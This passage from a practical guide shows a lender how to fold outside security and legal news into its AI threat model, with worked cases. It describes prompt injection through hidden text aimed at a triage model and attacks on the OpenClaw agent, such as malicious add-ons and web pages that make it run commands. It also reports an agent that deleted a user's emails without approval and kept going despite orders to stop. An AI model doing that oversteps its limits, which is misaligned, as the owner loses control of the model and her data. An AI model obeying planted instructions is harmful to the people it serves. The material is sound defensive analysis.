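Results for threat reports are less encouraging. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models on 350 reports. They performed inadequately on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers to repeated questions and were overconfident. Newer models are much more capable, so these results probably overstate today's error rate. But overconfidence is a particular problem in triage because nobody rechecks an item that a model has confidently discarded.

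The lender should measure the error rate on its own past decisions. The sample needs a fair number of items that mattered, since those are the ones a model must not miss. If a model keeps all 40 important items, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. If it misses two, the best estimate is 5%, but anything from under 1% to 17% is plausible. Overall accuracy would hide these misses, because a model that discarded every item would still be right most of the time.

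A model that triages threat intelligence reads text by strangers, some of whom write about attacking models. An article on prompt injection may quote a working attack word for word, and the model could follow it by accident. Someone could also plant instructions on purpose, for example by adding invisible text that tells any AI reader to classify a web page as irrelevant. The Brazilian court petition reportedly used much the same trick on a legal AI tool.

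The best protection is to let the triage model do very little. It should return one of the five outcomes and a reason, and should not be able to send messages, open links, change the threat model or block a domain. A program should strip hidden text before the model sees an item, although this won't stop instructions in the visible text. Items that match the component list should go to a person whatever the model recommends, and the analyst should read a random 20 of the items the model discards each week.

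Whoever acts on an item should read the original instead of the model's summary. ThreatCluster's summary of the MeetingTV case was mostly accurate, but it stated the central disputed allegation as fact.

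## From a triaged item to a changed threat model: five worked cases

When triage ends in "Review the threat model", the owner of the affected system has two weeks to decide what to change. An item should change the threat model if it does at least one of these things:

1. It adds a path to harm.
2. It shifts a likelihood enough to reorder the lender's priorities.
3. It raises or lowers a consequence.
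4. It shows that a control fails.

Otherwise the analyst files the item. No standard prescribes this test, and a bank with more staff could reasonably edit its threat model more often. The condition on likelihoods saves work. If the chance of a refund attack goes from 10% to 12% and the lender would still fix the same things in the same order, there is no benefit in updating the figure.

Four of the five items below are real. The last is hypothetical.

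### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email, files and other accounts. Three of the lender's sources covered it in 2026, and each dealt with a different problem.

On 9 February, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense published an investigation of four cases from 25 January to 3 February, all the work of researchers. One researcher found hundreds of control panels left open to the internet. Others put a malicious add-on in the agent's public registry and exploited a weakness to make it look trustworthy; it was downloaded more than 4,000 times within an hour. In the third case, one click on a malicious link gave an attacker control of the computer. In the last, hidden instructions on a web page made the agent run commands and keep accepting new ones afterwards.

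*MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes the recurring methods as chokepoints that adversaries rely on. Four demonstrations by researchers can't show that real attackers depend on them, though criminals were certainly interested. Conscia, an IT security company, reports that 341 add-ons in the registry, or 12% of the total, were malicious, and that most of these installed data-stealing software on Macs.

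The most useful observation for the lender is that a single OpenClaw agent both reads untrusted material and takes powerful actions. The customer service agent has the same design, since it reads borrowers' documents and starts refunds. But the threat model already contains that path, so the investigation alone would not change the line.

The vulnerability record, CVE-2026-25253, covers only the one-click flaw. Aviatrix, a cloud security company, lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1 as affected, and Conscia gives 2026.1.29 as the fixed version. Anyone who runs OpenClaw can act on these version numbers within minutes. The lender's service agent doesn't use OpenClaw, so the record doesn't apply to it. The security team should still search staff computers, because somebody may have installed OpenClaw without telling anyone, perhaps to sort their email.

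The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes a failure with no attacker. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for approval before changing anything in her inbox. According to Yue, the agent lost that instruction during context compaction, when an agent condenses earlier text to make room for more. It then began deleting her emails and ignored repeated orders to stop until she shut it down at the computer it ran on. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before failing on the much larger real one.

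The two incident databases give different accounts of what happened. AIID describes the agent as trying to delete emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds. Yue's own posts describe deletion, so AIID's title is probably too cautious. The disagreement about the cause matters more. OECD's machine-written explanation says the agent ignored a safety rule, whereas AIID reports that it had lost the rule. A different model might help with the first problem, but the second requires the owner to keep the rule somewhere the agent can't lose it.

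This incident passes the test because it shows that a control can fail. The center's investigation recommends human approval for risky actions, and Yue had asked for that, but only as an instruction in the agent's context. The lender's engineer should therefore check where each refund rule is kept. The refund software might enforce the $200 limit, while the rule that a refund must correspond to a fee charged in error is only a sentence in the agent's instructions. The agent could lose that sentence from its context in a long enough conversation.

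| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | Agent starts refunds nobody is owed | The same |
| Path | Hidden instructions in an uploaded document or an earlier message | The same, plus a long conversation in which the agent loses a refund rule |
| Likelihood | Someone will probably try within a year; success uncertain | The same for attacks; unknown for lost rules until staff test long conversations |
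| Cost | Up to $200 each time, until staff notice | The same |
| Controls | $200 limit; alarm on the daily total | The same, plus a check in the refund software that the fee exists, and a switch that turns off refunds without going through the agent |

### The Eightfold lawsuit

On 20 January 2026 two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold, whose software scores applicants for large employers. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) names Bayer, Chevron and Microsoft among its customers. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold gathers data on applicants from online sources, including social media profiles, and sells employers rankings that applicants have no chance to correct. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labelled people "team player" or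 "introvert" before anyone had read their applications.

The complaint, *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the federal law on credit reports and background checks, and on two California laws. Under this theory, the plaintiffs have to show that the scores are "consumer reports" and that Eightfold skipped the procedures the law requires for them. They don't have to prove bias, as the National Law Review points out.

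Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided. The case has moved from state to federal court. In April, Eightfold asked the judge to dismiss it, arguing that the law doesn't cover software that employers use internally to analyse what applicants tell them (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). The company repeated the argument in a July brief (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the theory as undecided. No court has found that the law applies to such scores or that Eightfold broke it.

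This suit adds a path to the lender's threat model, liability for scoring applicants without the proper notices. The line about older applicants stays as it is because, although the suit concerns the same kind of tool, the plaintiffs make no claim about how the scores treat older people.

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs also fault Eightfold for not obtaining the certifications that employers must give before they receive such reports. Under the same law, employers must also tell applicants about the report, get their written permission, and provide a copy before rejecting anyone because of it.

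| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | No line | Ranking tool scores applicants without notices the law requires |
| Path | | Supplier adds data from outside the application, and a court treats the score as a consumer report |
| Likelihood | | Low: no court has accepted the theory, and the inventory lists no outside data |
| Cost | | $600,000 to $6 million for each year's applicants, at worst |
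| Controls | | None yet; head of personnel to ask the supplier in writing which data it uses |

The cost is the statutory damages for each willful violation, $100 to $1,000 according to the National Law Review, multiplied by 6,000 applicants a year. A court would have to find a willful violation for every applicant to reach that total, so the true figure would probably be much lower.

The supplier's answer could settle most of this. If the tool uses only CVs, application forms and the lender's own past decisions, the lender can lower the likelihood further. If it also collects applicants' social media posts, a lawyer should look at it before the next hiring round.

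### The Regulation B change

The threat model needs an entry for the risk that the scoring model refuses some groups more often than their repayment justifies. Suppose the lender wrote that entry in early 2026 and estimated that a federal agency, a state and a private claimant each had a 3% yearly chance of bringing a case over unequal results. It put the cost of any such case at $2.5 million, the size of the Earnest settlement.

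expected cost = 3 × 0.03 × $2.5 million = $225,000 a year

Forged payslips, at three bad loans a month, cost 36 × $6,000 = $216,000 a year, so the scoring model came first.

After the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, the chief credit officer might lower the estimated chance of federal action to 0.5%. That would cut the expected cost to $162,500 and move forged payslips to the top of the list. The change passes the test because it reorders priorities.

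| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model treats applicants unfairly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Federal case over unequal results | 3% a year | 0.5% a year, until a court rules on the change or a new president takes office in January 2029 |
| State case | 3% a year | 3% a year |
| Private claim | 3% a year | 3% a year |
| Cost of a case | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Controls | None | None; right to test the model under discussion |

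The state figure stays at 3% because the states have not followed the federal agencies. Mills reports that 14 state attorneys general issued joint guidance on 17 September 2026 maintaining that disparate impact remains enforceable under state and federal law. The guidance responds to the Justice Department's opinion on hiring, so it is only indirect evidence about credit.

The new order doesn't change the decision about the scoring contract in June. If a right to test the model cost $20,000 a year and halved the remaining risk, it would save about $81,000, so it would still be worth buying. The calculation also leaves out the harm to applicants whom the model wrongly refuses.

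### Voice-cloning scams

AIID's batch for May to July 2026 includes several voice-cloning scams. Atherton lists a $13,000 extortion demand made to a man in Washington in what seemed to be his daughter's voice, a fake kidnapping call to a mother in the San Francisco Bay Area, and an imitation of a relative that cost a man in Indore, India, about $2,000. The cases date from November 2025 to May 2026 and appear close together only because editors added them in the same quarter.

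The analyst refers these to the fraud team. A criminal who used the method on the lender would imitate a borrower to pass the call centre's identity check. None of the lender's three AI systems takes part in that check, so the AI threat model doesn't change. It would need to be reviewed if the customer service agent began to answer phone calls.

The referral should include a question the fraud team can answer, such as whether anyone at the call centre treats a familiar voice as proof of identity. It should also mention Incident 1472, in which fraudsters in Ahmedabad reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's identity record. This case is closer to the lender's problem than the calls to frightened relatives are, although it involved no cloned voice, because the lender sends a login code to the borrower's phone. A criminal who can change the number on file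 will receive that code.

The fraud team then changes the line in its own records:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | A caller takes over a borrower's account | The same |
| Path | Stolen personal details | The same, plus a cloned voice or a fraudulent change of phone number |
| Controls | Security questions; code sent to the number on file | The same, plus a call to the old number before a new one takes effect |

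### A new technique on the watch list

Suppose the next monthly release of ATLAS adds a technique in which one agent passes hidden instructions to another, and MITRE labels it Feasible. The lender has only one agent, which talks only to borrowers. The attack cannot reach it, so none of the four conditions holds and the threat model stays the same.

The item goes on watch rather than straight to "Discard" because the collections department has asked for an agent of its own, to negotiate repayment plans. The log entry gives a trigger and a date:

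- **Trigger:** anyone proposes to connect the service agent to another agent, inside or outside the lender.
- **Review date:** 1 June 2027, if nothing has happened by then.
- **Owner:** the engineer who runs the service agent.

The label rising to Realized would be a poor trigger here, because the lender would still have only one agent. The label isn't a good enough reason to wait either, as the deepfake phishing entry shows. If the lender already had two connected agents, the engineer should try the attack on a copy of those agents instead of putting the attack on watch.

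A trigger works only if someone notices it. The lender could add the question "Does the watch list mention this?" to the form that staff fill in before giving an agent a new tool or connection. Otherwise, the collections department may connect its agent months before the engineer finds out.

### How early and how complete the sources were

| Event | Earliest source | Later source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
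| OpenClaw's one-click flaw | The fixed version, apparently from 29 January to judge by its number | MITRE's investigation, 9 February | 11 days |
| Yue's emails | Her own posts, about 23 February | AIID, 18 June | 115 days |
| Eightfold lawsuit | The complaint, 20 January | AIID, 3 July at the earliest | At least 164 days |
| Regulation B change | The final rule, 22 April | The rule took effect on 21 July | 90 days' warning |
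| Indore voice scam | Not known | AIID, 18 June at the earliest | At least 203 days after the event |

AIID numbers entries in the order that editors create them, so an earlier entry can show the earliest possible dates for the Eightfold and Indore entries. For example, Eightfold is Incident 1575, and Incident 1570 concerns an event on 3 July, so editors created the Eightfold entry no earlier than that day.

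A lender that relied on AIID for its question about hiring tools would have learned of the Eightfold suit more than five months after Bloomberg Government reported it. Legal news is the better source for that question, and Fisher Phillips had published advice for employers within a week. AIID's delay mattered less for Yue's emails, because moving a refund rule into software is as useful in June as in February, provided the agent hasn't lost the rule in the meantime. If software the lender runs has a flaw, learning of it even a few weeks late could be disastrous.

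The early sources also had gaps. The Eightfold complaint gives only the plaintiffs' side, and the company's full answer came three months later. Nobody appears to have examined Yue's agent independently, so the explanation about context compaction still comes only from her. AIID attaches only one news article to the incident, and no new evidence about the cause appeared in the extra four months. The vulnerability record was precise about versions but covered only one of the four problems MITRE described.

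The lender should therefore change its threat model once it has enough evidence to make a decision, and write down what evidence is still missing. The engineer doesn't need to know exactly why Yue's agent failed to test whether the lender's agent loses its rules.

### What organisations did after incidents

After changing a line, an owner often has to choose a control, and other organisations' responses are an obvious place to look. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) collected 9,705 entries from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with one news article for each. A language model read each article and listed what anyone had reportedly done after the incident. It found no response in 2,803 articles. A formatting fault lost nine more, and the model sorted the remaining 6,893 into categories.

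The researchers began with 23 kinds of mitigation that MIT had compiled from published frameworks. They added nine that were missing or too broadly defined, including court action, compensation and denial. At least one of the nine appears in more than three-quarters of the classified entries in each database. Frameworks written before an incident mostly describe steps an organisation can take itself, while much of the news coverage describes how courts, regulators and customers acted against it.

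| Reported response | Share of classified entries, lowest and highest of the three databases |
|---|---|
| Action by courts, police, regulators or governments | 33.5% to 44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1% to 42.8% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 19.5% to 25.2% |
| Compensation or commercial restrictions | 12.6% to 15.8% |
| Training or support for people | 10.8% to 16.5% |
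| Denial or avoidance | 3.3% to 4.4% |

These figures describe what reached the news, so they leave out companies that quietly narrow an agent's permissions, though they probably include those fined by a regulator. The study also used the first article linked to each incident, which often comes out before anyone has had time to fix the system or settle a claim. That may be one reason investigations are so common in the results and compensation is not. An incident can also count more than once if several databases include it.

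The sorting seems fairly consistent. Two people independently labelled 300 entries, and the model agreed with each of them more closely than they agreed with each other. A separate check found that 87% of the extracted statements were faithful to their articles. But the model and the people worked from the category names without the definitions, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. In one case, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, the model recorded that someone had restricted the system, but the article was referring to Apple's suspension of a different product.

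Popchanovska and colleagues didn't measure whether any response worked, or whether organisations carried out what they announced, so the lender can't use the table to choose between a filter and an approval step. It can use individual cases to fill in the cost column. Air Canada's chatbot incorrectly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The case fits the lender's third line, where an agent gives a borrower wrong information about a debt, and supports the entry "Small per case". It also suggests that the lender shouldn't count on avoiding liability by blaming the agent.

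In roughly 20 to 25% of the study's classified entries, someone restricted or withdrew the system, so the lender should decide in advance who may do that and how. Yue had to run to her computer to intervene, so the lender should make sure its head of customer service can switch off refunds from a phone, even on a Sunday. Staff should test this before an incident.

### Owners, review dates and measures

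The person who can carry out a change should own it. If the analyst owns every change, the threat model will be up to date, but the agent's refund rule will still be in the wrong place.

| Change | Owner | Due | Evidence that it is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move refund rules into software; add the off switch | Engineer who runs the agent | Before the next quarterly decision on refunds | A copy of the agent keeps to the rules in a very long conversation |
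| Find out which data the ranking tool uses | Head of personnel | Before the next hiring round | Written answer from the supplier |
| Split the legal likelihoods for the scoring model | Chief credit officer | Before the June contract renewal | A contract decision that refers to the new figures |
| Call the old number before changing it | Head of the fraud team | Date set by the fraud team | Test calls to the call centre |

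The test with a long conversation is important because Yue's agent had passed weeks of small tests, and a few short chats would show very little.

Each line also needs a trigger for review, and an event is usually better than a fixed date. The federal likelihood for the scoring model is due for review when a court rules on Regulation B, and the Eightfold line when the judge decides whether to dismiss the case. For lines without an obvious event, once a year is probably enough. The fraud team's lines may need more frequent review because criminals change their methods quickly.

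The lender should retire a line when the path it describes no longer exists. If staff begin to approve every refund, the agent can no longer pay out money on its own, and the lender should narrow the line to the chance that a tired employee approves a bad request. A year without reported incidents isn't a reason to retire a line, especially where most harm goes unreported. Watch entries need stricter treatment. If an entry has passed two review dates without its trigger occurring, the analyst should either write a better trigger or discard the entry.

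Retired lines belong in an archive with the date and the reason. As in the Earnest case, a claim can concern conduct that ended years earlier. A lender that had deleted its old threat model would struggle to show what it knew at the time and how it responded.

It is harder to measure whether all this is worth doing. The number of items read shows only that the analyst was busy. The number of changes to the threat model is better, but a team that has to report it will soon find reasons to edit cells. Three other measures would tell the lender more:

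- **Changed decisions.** Before reading an item, the owner writes one sentence about what they plan to do. Afterwards the analyst records whether the plan changed.
- **Delay.** The analyst counts the days from the earliest public source to the owner's decision. For the Eightfold suit, the count starts on 20 January, whatever date the analyst first heard of it.
- **Misses.** After any harm at the lender, someone searches the log and the main sources for a warning that the team discarded or never saw.

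By the first measure, the five cases were moderately successful. The engineer moved a rule, the head of personnel wrote to a supplier, and the fraud team added a call. The Regulation B change reordered the list but didn't alter a decision, and the watch item led to no action, as intended.

Five hours of triage a week is 260 hours a year, or about $19,500 at $75 an hour. Refund theft alone doesn't justify that expense, because even after the confidential alert in the earlier example, the lender expected to lose only $2,500 a year to it. Monitoring pays for itself only if, every few years, it improves a decision about an expensive line such as the scoring contract. If two years pass and no owner has changed a plan because of an outside item, the lender should first rewrite its intelligence requirements and, if that doesn't help, follow fewer sources.
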